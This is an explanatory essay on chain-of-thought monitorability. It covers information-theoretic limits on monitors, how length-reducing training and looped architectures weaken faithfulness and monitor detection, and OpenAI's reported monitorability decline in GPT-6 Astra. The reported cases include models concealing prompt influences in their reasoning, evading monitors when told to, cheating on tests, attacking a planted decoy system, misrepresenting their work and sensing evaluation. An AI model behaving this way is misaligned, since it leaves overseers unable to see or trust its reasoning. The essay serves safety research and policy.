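All these scores record how a monitor did on a set of examples. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues examine the limits any monitor could face in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, first published in February 2026. In their account, a model receives a prompt, writes a chain of thought and produces an output. The monitor sees the prompt and the chain of thought, and has to guess whether the output has some property, such as containing code that cheats on its tests.

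They measure the benefit of the chain of thought, which they call uplift, by comparing two ideal monitors, one that sees only the prompt and one that also sees the reasoning. Each makes the best possible guess from what it sees, and the uplift is the difference in their accuracy.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The chain of thought can help someone guess a property of the output only if it carries information about the output beyond what the prompt gives. Without that information, the uplift is zero.

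But it is not sufficient, because it may concern the wrong part of the output. Imagine a program that is equally likely to be long or short and, independently, equally likely to be honest or a cheat. There are two yes-or-no questions about it, or two bits of uncertainty. If the chain of thought reveals only the length, it carries one full bit about the output and nothing about cheating. Anwar and colleagues express this by splitting the information into two parts:

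information about the output = information about the property + information about everything else in the output

Only the first part can help the monitor, and it sets a ceiling on the uplift:

uplift ≤ √(2 × information about the property)

With information measured in natural units (one bit is about 0.69), 0.02 units could raise accuracy by at most √0.04, or 20 percentage points.

Even information about the right property may not improve the monitor's guesses. If the prompt suggests a 1% chance of cheating and the reasoning raises it to 10%, "honest" is still the best guess, so accuracy does not change. A safety team might want to review every run with a 10% chance of cheating, so accuracy can understate how useful the reasoning is.

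This analysis explains why necessary reasoning does not guarantee monitorability. If a model needs its chain of thought to produce the right output, the text must carry some information about that output, but not necessarily about the property the monitor is looking for. For example, a model may need to write out unit conversions to reach a medical diagnosis, but those conversions may not reveal that property.

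### Where the remaining error comes from

The text determines the best result that a monitor could achieve. Real monitors do worse, and Anwar and colleagues divide their shortfall into two errors, both of which belong to the monitor:

- The information gap is the error a monitor makes in predicting, from the reasoning, what the model will do.
- Elicitation error is the error it makes in judging whether that output would have the property.

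Suppose a model writes that it will "handle the listed inputs separately", meaning that it will store the expected answers for the test inputs. A monitor has an information gap if it does not detect this meaning, and makes an elicitation error if it detects the meaning but does not classify the plan as cheating. A better definition of cheating would help only with the elicitation error.

Anwar and colleagues prove that the two errors together limit how far a monitor's performance can fall below that of the ideal monitor. They expect elicitation error to be the larger of the two for current models, which are not very good at hiding information in their text. If so, developers may be able to improve monitoring considerably by using a more capable monitor or giving it more time to reason, without changing the monitored model.

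The account does not obviously cover everything that researchers call monitorability. It assumes that the monitored property depends only on the output and perhaps the prompt, which is true of whether a program cheats. But the prompt and answer can't establish whether the colleague's remark caused the diagnosis, because a model that had ignored the remark could have given the same answer. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not apply when the monitor is looking for something about the reasoning process or the model itself, such as whether the model knows it is being tested.

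### A property of the model or of a combination

Researchers often speak of monitorability as a property of the model. Xiong and colleagues call it an intrinsic property, "independent of the monitor's specific capabilities", but a few sentences later they say that a higher score means better monitorability "with respect to the applied monitor". Emmons and colleagues say that monitorability depends on the monitor, and Fu and colleagues say that it depends on both the model and the monitoring setup.

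The scores depend on the monitor. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested six reasoning models and found that monitors often flagged harmless reasoning. If a monitor catches 80% of the cheating but passes only 60% of the honest runs, the score is 0.48. A monitor that catches the same share of cheating but passes 90% of the honest runs raises the score to 0.72, even though the model's output is unchanged.

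Monitorability could be defined coherently as a property of the model by reference to an ideal monitor, whose accuracy depends on what the model writes and not on the faults of any real monitor. This is probably close to what Xiong and colleagues mean, but nobody can build an ideal monitor. They used one language model as their main monitor and a second one as a check. Even an ideal monitor's result would depend on the property it has to detect, since a text can fully reveal a program's length without revealing whether the program cheats.

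Xiong and colleagues have evidence that some of the variation comes from the model. As they trained two small models, the scores on science, programming and general questions tended to rise and fall together, though mathematics followed this pattern less closely. Because all these tests used hints, they suggest that a model that reveals hints in one subject also does so in others, but not that it would reveal every kind of misbehaviour.

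In runtime verification, Bollig's general definition describes a rule as monitorable for a particular system and a particular observer. Researchers in that field usually assume that the observer sees every event and that the program could do anything, so they can simply call a rule monitorable without specifying the system or observer. Similarly, AI researchers can fairly say that one model is more monitorable than another if they fix the monitor, the property, the tasks and what the monitor may read. If any of these changes, they need to measure both models again.

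The medical case shows how these choices affect what a monitor can detect. A monitor reading the 900 tokens could easily tell that the model had considered depression, but not that the colleague's remark had changed the diagnosis. If the monitor could also read a few runs without the remark, it could detect the influence by comparing the answers.

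## Where separate terms clarified: shorter reasoning and monitoring tests

If faithfulness and monitorability are separate properties, changing a model's reasoning should sometimes damage one without damaging the other. Efficiency training is a good test because it can remove more than half of the reasoning text, and safety researchers had predicted it would do harm. In October 2026, Lewis-Lim and colleagues published scores for both properties before and after such training. A month later, Li, Ma and colleagues examined whether evidence for one property can substitute for evidence of the other in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026).

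### Three ways to shorten a chain of thought

The simplest method is a fixed budget, which cuts off responses at a set length during training. Hou, Zhang and colleagues used one in *ThinkPrune* (2025). With a limit of 4,000 tokens, a correct response of 3,900 tokens earns the same reward as one of 900, so the limit doesn't push responses that are already short to get shorter. Hou and colleagues lowered the limit in stages, from 4,000 to 3,000 to 2,000. On four sets of maths problems, one small model's average response fell from 10,355 tokens to 3,574, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 56.8% to 57.4%. A larger model lost about three points of accuracy when its responses shrank by half.

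Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, set a target for each problem instead. They added an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" and used this reward:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × (tokens above or below the target)

A correct response to that instruction earns 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 whether it is 500 or 1,500 tokens long. The model therefore learns to match the requested length, whether short or long. On maths problems it missed the target by about 3% on average. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the company behind that Korean model also used Aggarwal and Welleck's rewards to teach it to respect limits between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens.

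The developers of Kimi k1.5, a Chinese model, compared a model's attempts with each other. The model tries the same problem several times, and each correct attempt earns a bonus that depends on where its length falls in the group:

bonus = 0.5 − (length − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)

If the attempts range from 400 to 1,200 tokens, a correct 600-token attempt gets 0.5 − 200/800 = 0.25, and the longest gets −0.5. A wrong answer can lose points for length but can't gain any for brevity. This group length penalty keeps favoring shorter responses however short they become, because one attempt is usually longer than the rest. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes gentler versions that other researchers have tried, including one that is more lenient on long responses and another that changes with the model's accuracy.

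### Why safety researchers expected harm

None of these methods rewards or punishes what the text contains, but safety researchers were still worried, partly because of an earlier finding by Bowen Baker's group at OpenAI. Penalising a model for revealing in its reasoning that it was cheating had taught it to hide the intention and keep cheating. A length penalty might also lead a model to drop such admissions, because they use tokens without helping to make the answer correct. Korbak and colleagues had listed rewards for brevity among the threats to monitorability.

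The earlier evidence that Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite was mixed. Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this on toy tasks. MacDermott and colleagues found that a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect, although their models learned to exploit the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Each group tested only one kind of penalty and measured only monitorability.

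### Measuring faithfulness by prediction

Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured faithfulness using a simulatability measure from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). Under this measure, a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model says that a patient's age decided its diagnosis, a reader should expect a different answer for an otherwise identical patient who is much older. Mayne and colleagues wanted an alternative to hint tests because hints sway newer models less often, leaving researchers fewer cases to examine.

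A second model, the predictor, reads a question, the first model's answer to it and a slightly different question. It predicts the first model's answer to the new question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the improvement in the predictor's accuracy as a share of the largest improvement possible:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

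For Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, the predictors in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' study were right 68.30% of the time without the chain of thought and 77.76% with it:

(77.76 − 68.30) ÷ (100 − 68.30) = 9.46 ÷ 31.70 = 29.8%

The text removed about 30% of the predictors' errors. A score of 0 means the text didn't help, and a negative score means it misled them.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models and got scores between 11% and 37%. They mostly used the explanations models give users, but reached the same conclusion with chains of thought. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a self-driving car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to continue, and its explanation was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and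 the women, it chose to swerve.

### What happened to faithfulness

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, on 2,223 competition maths problems. They tested Aggarwal and Welleck's method with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, and the fixed budget and group length penalty with one setting each. That made five settings per model and 15 in all. To measure faithfulness, they used seven sets of questions from Mayne and colleagues. In six, the model predicts something about a person from a short description, such as whether a patient has diabetes or an employee will leave. The seventh contains dilemmas like the one about the car.

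Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. The largest drops were in Olmo3-7B, where target-length training roughly halved the score, from 38.4% to between 20% and 22%. But the fixed budget shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 42% and Olmo3-7B's by 29% without lowering either model's score. The group length penalty cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% while its score rose modestly, from 29.8% to 33.1%, which shows that much shorter reasoning need not be less faithful.

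The losses occurred mainly because the models had become less consistent. If a model gives answer A to the same question only 60% of the time, no explanation can help a predictor be right more than 60% of the time. To measure this, the researchers asked each question ten times and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always guesses the model's most common answer. Across the 15 settings, changes in faithfulness correlated at 0.87 with changes in consistency, but only at 0.46 with changes in length.

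On the diabetes questions, for example, Olmo3-7B initially answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After training with a 1,000-token target, it answered yes in 91% of samples for patients in the diabetic range, about half for those in the prediabetic range and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented glucose as the main factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. The faithfulness score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

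The chain of thought itself also became more misleading in cases where a small change to the question changed the model's answer. Before training, it already lowered the predictors' accuracy in these cases by 2 to 3 points, and training lowered it by another 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings. Readers most need the explanation in these cases, since a predictor that always expects the same answer will do well on the rest.

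### What happened to monitorability

The researchers measured monitorability with the intervention version of g-mean², which scores how well a monitor detects the influence of something added to the prompt. Their monitor saw only the chain of thought.

In one test, the prompt revealed the user's preferences in a summary or through material such as emails. No trained model's score fell more than 0.08 below its starting point, even when its reasoning was up to 70% shorter. The shortest texts still opened by summarising the user's views and relating the answer to them; one began, "Since Greg is left leaning".

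The medical questions with a misleading remark were harder. Most of the trained models lost 0.1 or less, but all three trained with a 512-token target lost more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B, for example, fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Scores fell more when a model's text had shortened more relative to its own text before training. Absolute length does not explain the drops, since Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target still wrote more than Qwen3-8B did after fixed-budget training, yet scored 0.49 against 0.83.

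One question described a 15-year-old with rigid muscles and a high fever after surgery, who needed the drug dantrolene. The researchers added a remark that doctors most often choose cyproheptadine, and Qwen3-8B chose it both before and after training with the 512-token target. The model cited the remark as its reason before training but gave a clinical argument afterwards. In 6% of the cases where Qwen3-8B followed such a remark before training, the monitor wrongly judged that the model had ignored it. That share rose to 40% after training.

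Qwen3-4B more often kept the remark but presented it as agreement with its own conclusion, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma". The share of such cases rose from 11% to 37%. A keyword search would have counted these cases as acknowledgements, a problem that Young's comparison of classifiers had exposed.

Two settings show that faithfulness and monitorability can change independently, which a single score for "oversight" would have hidden. With the 512-token target, Qwen3-8B's faithfulness score barely changed, from 29.8% to 30.6%, while its monitorability on the medical questions fell by more than 0.2. With the 3,000-token target, Qwen3-4B's faithfulness score fell from 32.7% to 26.4%, while its monitorability fell only slightly.

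Neither score measures how easily the model is swayed. Training did not make the models more likely to please the user, but it made some of them more likely to follow a misleading medical remark. For example, the remark about what doctors most often choose raised Olmo3-7B's chance of giving the wrong answer by 39 percentage points after training with the group length penalty, compared with 25 points before training. A monitor may catch as large a share of these errors as it did before training, but there will be more of them.

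All three models are small, and none of the tests involved an agent that takes many actions. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tried models with up to 32 billion parameters on tasks with hidden sabotage, but the models could not complete the tasks reliably enough to be evaluated.

### How far the result depends on simulatability

A model that wavers between two answers could explain each one accurately, and so be faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. It would still score lower on simulatability, because an observer could not predict its next answer. Much of the drop in faithfulness that Lewis-Lim and colleagues report is therefore a drop in predictability, as they make clear.

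One way to separate the two is to divide each score by the ideal predictor's score, which is the most that any text could achieve for that model. The last column of this table does so for their figures:

| Model | Training | Score | Highest possible score | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 29.8% | 66.4% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | Group length penalty | 33.1% | 67.5% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 32.7% | 64.0% | 51% |
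| Qwen3-4B | Group length penalty | 23.0% | 49.2% | 47% |
| Olmo3-7B | None | 38.4% | 73.0% | 53% |
| Olmo3-7B | 3,000-token target | 20.3% | 47.1% | 43% |

Olmo3-7B's score fell by almost half, but its score as a share of the maximum possible fell only from 53% to 43%. This share fell in all 11 settings where faithfulness fell, so inconsistency explains most of the decline but not all of it.

Simulatability can also overrate explanations because, as Jacovi and Goldberg had warned, a false explanation can still be useful. Mayne and colleagues provide a way to check this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which they take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. But the replacement explanations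 still scored about 90% as high. Most of the score therefore reflects good reasons for the answer that another model could also have given, and only a small part depends on knowing how the original model decided.

An explanation can also be faithful but of little use. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) gives the example of a network's raw weights, which describe the network exactly but would hardly help a person predict its answers.

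The choice of names matters as much as the choice of measure. The medical test is a hint test, which many researchers have used to measure faithfulness. If Lewis-Lim and colleagues had followed that usage, they could have reported from the same data that faithfulness mostly survives efficiency training. Because they ran both tests and described each one, a reader who disagrees with the labels can still use the findings. Developers can use the second test to judge whether a monitor will catch outside influence, and the first is more useful for learning which facts about a patient drive the model's decisions.

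### When a monitor fails on reasoning with internal support

Li and colleagues studied the distinction using a model's internal activity. In their security study, a 14-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek family judged whether each of 200 pieces of code had a vulnerability. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take the model's internal activity as input, to tell whether its reasoning contained a particular step. The probes did well, but so did classifiers that saw only the words, so the probes may just have detected the text the model was reading.

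The researchers got better evidence by suppressing the pattern of network activity that one probe associated with identifying a vulnerability. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. That step also disappeared from the written reasoning in 13 of the 27 cases that had contained it. This suggests that the written step had some connection to how the model reached its verdict, although the result for verdicts had borderline statistical significance.

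Three OpenAI models then acted as a jury. They saw the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer, and had to label the analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. They matched the human label 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. In one case the jury unanimously accepted the model's false claim that null characters, which mark the end of a text in the C programming language, would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy. There was enough memory because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character.

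The monitor's failure is a narrow result, because the researchers deliberately filled the test set with cases that monitors get wrong. A jury of models from three companies did better than the baseline at separating correct analyses from the rest (71% against 53%), though one juror returned usable votes in only 15 of the 59 cases. The jury also had to judge whether a technical argument was right, which is harder than noticing that a model has written "Let's hack". Still, the study clearly shows a monitor making a mistake that a more faithful text would not have prevented, because the model's argument was visible and the jurors missed the error in it.

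### When a monitor succeeds without the reasoning

In the second study, Li and colleagues gave the same model 398 multiple-choice questions with and without a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer. In 48 cases, the model answered correctly without the remark but chose the professor's answer with it. One question was what a speech by Pope Urban II about Jerusalem illustrated. The model correctly chose pilgrimage without the remark, but chose the rebuilding of trade routes when told the professor favoured that answer.

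A monitor correctly sorted 22 cases into 11 in which the model had switched to the professor's answer and 11 in which it had not. It saw the model's reasoning and final answer, but also the correct answer, which a monitor would not have in normal use. The final answer was the professor's in every switched case and correct in every other case, so the monitor could have sorted all 22 just by comparing the final answer with the correct one. The test therefore does not show that the reasoning helped the monitor.

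The researchers also looked for a small part of the network that controls whether the model defers to the professor. They copied internal activity from a run without the remark into a run with it and measured how far the model moved back towards the correct answer. Suppose the model rates the correct answer 4 units above the professor's without the remark and 2 units below it with the remark. If copying the activity at one place puts the correct answer 1 unit above the professor's, it has restored 3 of the 6 units, or 50%. A place that controls deference should restore much more in cases where the model switched its answer than in the others.

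Li and colleagues tried seven versions of this test. One search found promising places, but the difference disappeared when they retested those places and when they used cases outside the search. They leave open the possibility that a mechanism exists, since deference may be spread across the network or their methods may be too weak to find it. They also do not conclude that the reasoning is false. In the cases they examined, 73% of the texts mentioned the professor, but a mention does not show how the professor's remark affected the answer.

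There were only 22 cases, and the researchers had chosen them using an earlier round of the copying test. Neither study includes a text proven to be faithful or unfaithful. The studies show that evidence about a monitor cannot replace evidence about the text, or vice versa. Lewis-Lim and colleagues provide the more direct evidence that the two properties can change separately, at least if one accepts simulatability as a measure of faithfulness.

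### Four properties and a licensing statement

Li and colleagues use these results to separate four properties:

| Property | Question | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning visibility | Can an observer see any of the reasoning? | The company releases only a summary |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Does the text reflect the network's computation? | The model justifies an answer it reached in another way |
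| Mechanistic localizability | Can researchers find a compact part of the network that controls the behaviour? | The computation is spread across the network |
| Behavioural monitorability | Can a given monitor detect a given property better than a baseline? | The information is there, but the monitor cannot use it |

Under one proposal, anyone who makes a claim about oversight should attach a licensing statement. The statement identifies the property and what the researchers examined (internal activity, raw reasoning, a summary or an explanation for users), and lists each link the claim depends on. Each link is supported by a test, unsupported after a test, or assumed. A conclusion is licensed if tests support every link it needs, conditionally licensed if some links are assumed, and not licensed if any link is unsupported.

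Their example is a university that wants to know whether an AI tutor gives in to false appeals to authority. Based on the study of the professor's remark, the university may use the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases. It may assume only conditionally that the tutor's answers are based on the stated reasoning, because nobody has tested that link. It must not present the reasoning to students as an account of how the tutor reached its answer.

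The first of these conclusions is too generous to chain-of-thought monitoring, because the answer key produced the result. Li and colleagues disclose this in the full statement, but a reader who saw only the word "licensed" would miss it. The label "unsupported" has a similar weakness, because it covers both links that a test refuted and links that a test left unresolved. The statement is most useful for making researchers write down their assumptions. In the case of the woman with the underactive thyroid, researchers would have to say whether they had tested the link between the colleague's remark and the 900 tokens, or had only read the tokens and found them convincing.

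### Saving tokens by changing the network

Developers can also make reasoning more efficient by changing the network itself. A looped model sends its internal results through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. Using 48 layers four times gives an effective depth of 192 layers, with no extra weights to store. Korbak and colleagues had warned that models that can do more reasoning steps internally might not need to write them down.

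In September 2026, Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had used looping, which reuses a model's layers, in part of its new Astra model, and that safety experts feared losing the ability to monitor what AI agents were thinking. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka doubted that the early reports had described the technique accurately. He argued that looping does not suppress written reasoning, and that although it may let a model manage with fewer tokens, making the model larger would too. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post, argues that the danger depends on how many loops a model uses and whether developers can easily add more. Its author guessed that Astra uses three or four.

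*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) measured the monitorability of small public models. Two of them, from the Ouro family, normally use four loops but can run with more, so the researchers could change the depth without changing the weights. They put a suggested answer in the prompt and told the model to hide that it was using the suggestion. When the smaller model went from four loops to eight, its monitorability score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic problems, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. Scores on the other five tasks did not decline consistently.

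The reasoning texts did not get systematically shorter, so length does not explain the drops. In one logic problem, the model with four loops openly worked towards the user's suggested answer. With six loops it treated the suggestion as a check on its own work, and with eight it gave the same answer without mentioning the suggestion. Lewis-Lim and colleagues had seen both kinds of concealment after efficiency training, although their models had not been told to hide anything.

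Looped models were not generally less monitorable. Wang and colleagues compared another looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. When told to hide the suggestion, it averaged 78.8%, while the others ranged from 66.2% to 79.3%. The models also differed in training, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the test that changed only the number of loops. Together, the results suggest that depth can affect monitorability on some tasks, but not that every looped model is unreadable. They also may not apply to Astra, which is far more capable than any model in the study.

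If written reasoning became less informative, researchers might try to read a model's loops directly. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained probes on a tiny looped model to detect whether its input leaked information about the reward. The probes were perfectly accurate at every loop, but so were probes that saw only the input. Their accuracy therefore did not show that the loops revealed anything about the model's reasoning.

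### Whether the communities were trading

Lewis-Lim and colleagues took their training methods from efficiency research, their measure of faithfulness from research on explanations, and their monitoring test from safety research. Combining these let them examine which ways of saving tokens damage which kind of oversight. Efficiency researchers can see from the results that the group length penalty worked well on Qwen3-8B but badly on Qwen3-4B, and safety researchers can learn to compare a model's reasoning with what the same model wrote before training, instead of setting a minimum length for every model.

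This meets several of Galison's conditions for a trading zone. The communities have different standards of success, and each has something another can use. They can also agree on what they are exchanging without agreeing on what reasoning is, because anyone can calculate the two scores from a model's outputs. In Galison's terms, the scores are closest to a jargon, the simplest kind of trading language.

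The evidence for exchange in both directions is weaker. One team borrowed tools from three literatures, but Hou and colleagues, like Aggarwal and Welleck, had judged their methods by accuracy and length. The evidence would be much stronger if efficiency researchers began to choose between methods partly by their monitorability scores. As one possible step, Mayne and colleagues suggest rewarding models for explanations that help others predict the models' behaviour. Research on internal mechanisms has contributed least so far, since neither Li and colleagues nor Fatima found a mechanism that could be used to check the text.

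Researchers also use the shared term "monitorability" for different measurements. Lewis-Lim and colleagues' score counts false alarms against a monitor, while Wang and colleagues' score leaves them out, as Bürger and colleagues' did. An efficiency researcher who compared Lewis-Lim's score with Wang's to decide between shorter text and more loops would be comparing different quantities.

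## How the terms entered company reports and policy

Companies and governments began to rely on the word "monitorability" before researchers had agreed on how to score it. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked AI developers to measure monitorability and publish the results. By September 2026, an industry body had endorsed the idea, and OpenAI had reported that its newest model was harder to monitor than the one before.

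### The industry brief of January 2026

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. On January 27, 2026, it published *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which recommends four norms. Developers should publish monitorability tests, avoid training the chain of thought to "look nice", prefer network designs that cannot reason at length without writing the reasoning out, and use monitorability scores when deciding how to build a model. The Forum qualifies two of these with "all else equal" and says other considerations may override several of its recommendations.

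According to the Forum, the tests would measure the "clarity, coherence, and faithfulness of a model's Chain of Thought" and provide "a concrete score for its transparency". That score would combine three properties, though a text can have any of them without the others. If a developer marked each out of 100 and averaged the marks, a model with 95 for clarity, 95 for coherence and 20 for faithfulness would score 70, the same as a model with 70 for each. The 900 tokens that explained the woman's diagnosis without mentioning the colleague would resemble the first model's text, because they were easy to follow but wrong about what decided the answer.

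The Forum does not say how to combine the three, so a developer could still report them separately. A bigger problem is that its description doesn't involve a monitor. Korbak and colleagues, whom the Forum cites, had treated tests of faithfulness as a poor proxy for monitorability, but six months later the Forum included that proxy in its description.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Guan and colleagues published OpenAI's monitor-based tests in December 2025. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) identifies OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking system card, from March 2026, as the first from any developer to report, in a standard model release, how much a monitor gains from reading the chain of thought. OpenAI published similar figures for GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

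On September 3, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) listed lower monitorability among the seven most important things to know about the GPT-6 Astra release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described the change as "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models".

In the tests, Astra performed a task and a monitor answered a question about what it had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer or whether its code cheated. The monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. OpenAI checked the monitor's verdicts against known answers and summarised them with g-mean², which combines sensitivity and specificity. It also varied what the monitor could read:

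| What the monitor could read | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
| Actions and final outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the drop in the first row came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length.

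The gap did not close in two tests. One, Health Queries: Patient Opinion, resembles the case of the colleague's remark. Material that OpenAI added to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged the added material more often than Sol's did, which OpenAI counts as a clear improvement in faithfulness and legibility. Anyone asking whether Astra became more or less faithful therefore has to specify whether they mean the chain of thought or the final answers.

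The higher scores in the second row are also partly misleading. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored higher because it hid them less skilfully. In another, most of the difference came from two cases where the monitor misjudged Sol. OpenAI explains both results, and without those explanations readers would have taken the higher scores as good news.

Astra could also do many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning, and it had more control over the reasoning it did write. OpenAI told models to write their reasoning in a particular form, such as alternating capital and small letters. Astra complied in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI calls this ability controllability and considers it undesirable, because a model that can reshape its reasoning on request might also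 be able to disguise it. When OpenAI told the models to evade monitoring, Astra succeeded more often than Sol.

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that models reasoned better without writing out their reasoning when initial training had made them better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. The researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

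This forecast rests on two proxies that OpenAI itself calls imperfect, controllability and the ability to reason without writing. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) ran six of Guan and colleagues' tests on 12 models and found that the link between controllability and monitorability depended on the kind of control and the test, which is a reason to be careful with the first proxy.

### Why OpenAI released it anyway

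OpenAI's main argument for releasing Astra was that it behaved better than Sol. The company had each model replay 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

However, OpenAI judged misbehaviour in these replays from the chain of thought, which it had just described as less informative. If the monitor had caught 80% of Sol's severe cases but only 37% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved about equally often, roughly 90 times each. Such a large gap in detection rates would be surprising, but a lower count is weaker evidence of better behaviour when the monitor has less information.

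Other tests avoid this problem because they record what the model did. In one, OpenAI planted a decoy system that the model could attack instead of solving a very hard problem. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol made a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. The evidence that Astra behaved better is therefore reasonably good. However, OpenAI warns that its tests cover only some situations and that Astra more often showed signs of knowing it was being tested.

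### How the press, researchers and a senator responded

The term "monitorability" soon reached the headlines, as in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* found the system card "not reassuring". In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report changes in monitorability.

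Some of the strongest concern came from two people at OpenAI, both quoted in The Stack. Tomek Korbak, a lead author of the 2025 paper who was by then at the company, wrote that he was "deeply worried" and that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now". His colleague Micah Carroll wanted AI companies to agree on "shared bounds for monitorability".

Researchers proposed rules for developers. Davies and Bearman describe a proposal by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues that developers report the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps, and that outsiders verify the result. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind wanted any developer that moves away from written reasoning to show that monitorability has not declined.

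On September 9, 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask why the company had released a model that it knew was better at evading accountability. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its own AI agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Blumenthal thought OpenAI was now making similar incidents harder to investigate. He used the case to argue for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to his press release on Capitol Releases, the bill would require developers of advanced AI to submit information to the Department of Energy before deployment.

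The letter cites a social media post by Korbak for the phrase "less monitorable", so the term reached the Senate partly through a person who had helped spread it among researchers. Blumenthal also calls Astra "more prone to deception", which conflates being harder to monitor with being more deceptive. A model that is harder to monitor does not necessarily deceive more, although it is harder to show that it doesn't. In OpenAI's coding tests, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra did.

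Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it was too early to tell whether Astra was part of a trend. But on December 2, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the government's own testers at the AI Security Institute, reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening.

### Whether the disclosure had any force

The decline might well have gone unnoticed outside OpenAI if there had been no name for it and no repeatable test. Customers do not see Astra's raw reasoning, and a vague remark that it had become harder to follow would have given the press and the Senate little to quote. Other companies made similar admissions. Anthropic raised concerns about its most powerful models, and Google DeepMind said that monitoring Gemini 4 Argon was "more challenging compared to past models", though the reasoning was still legible.

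But the disclosure did not stop the release, which OpenAI announced in the same document. The company promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but did not say what the limit was. It also made an exception for new ways of showing that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The Forum's brief had set no limit either. Davies and Bearman see the case as a sign that reputational pressure may not be enough.

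Companies used the term to report a problem, but nobody had made it a condition for releasing a model. A company holding back or changing a model because of a monitorability score would be stronger evidence of the term's influence. Disclosure may even put a company at a disadvantage, because careful tests give critics more to quote than a rival's vaguer ones. Comparable reports from every company would reduce that disadvantage.

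### Five conditions and five indicators

Davies and Bearman, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose what such reports should contain. An earlier version appeared in July 2026, and they updated it in the autumn to take account of Astra. They describe chain-of-thought monitoring as a chain of five conditions, each with an indicator for developers to disclose:

| Condition | Indicator | What developers would disclose |
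|---|---|---|
| The chain of thought exists, and complex reasoning needs it | Third-party access and architecture | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, for qualified outsiders |
| People can read it | Naturalness | A legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| It reflects the model's actual computation | Faithfulness | Results of hint tests, tests that alter the reasoning, and paraphrase tests |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses |
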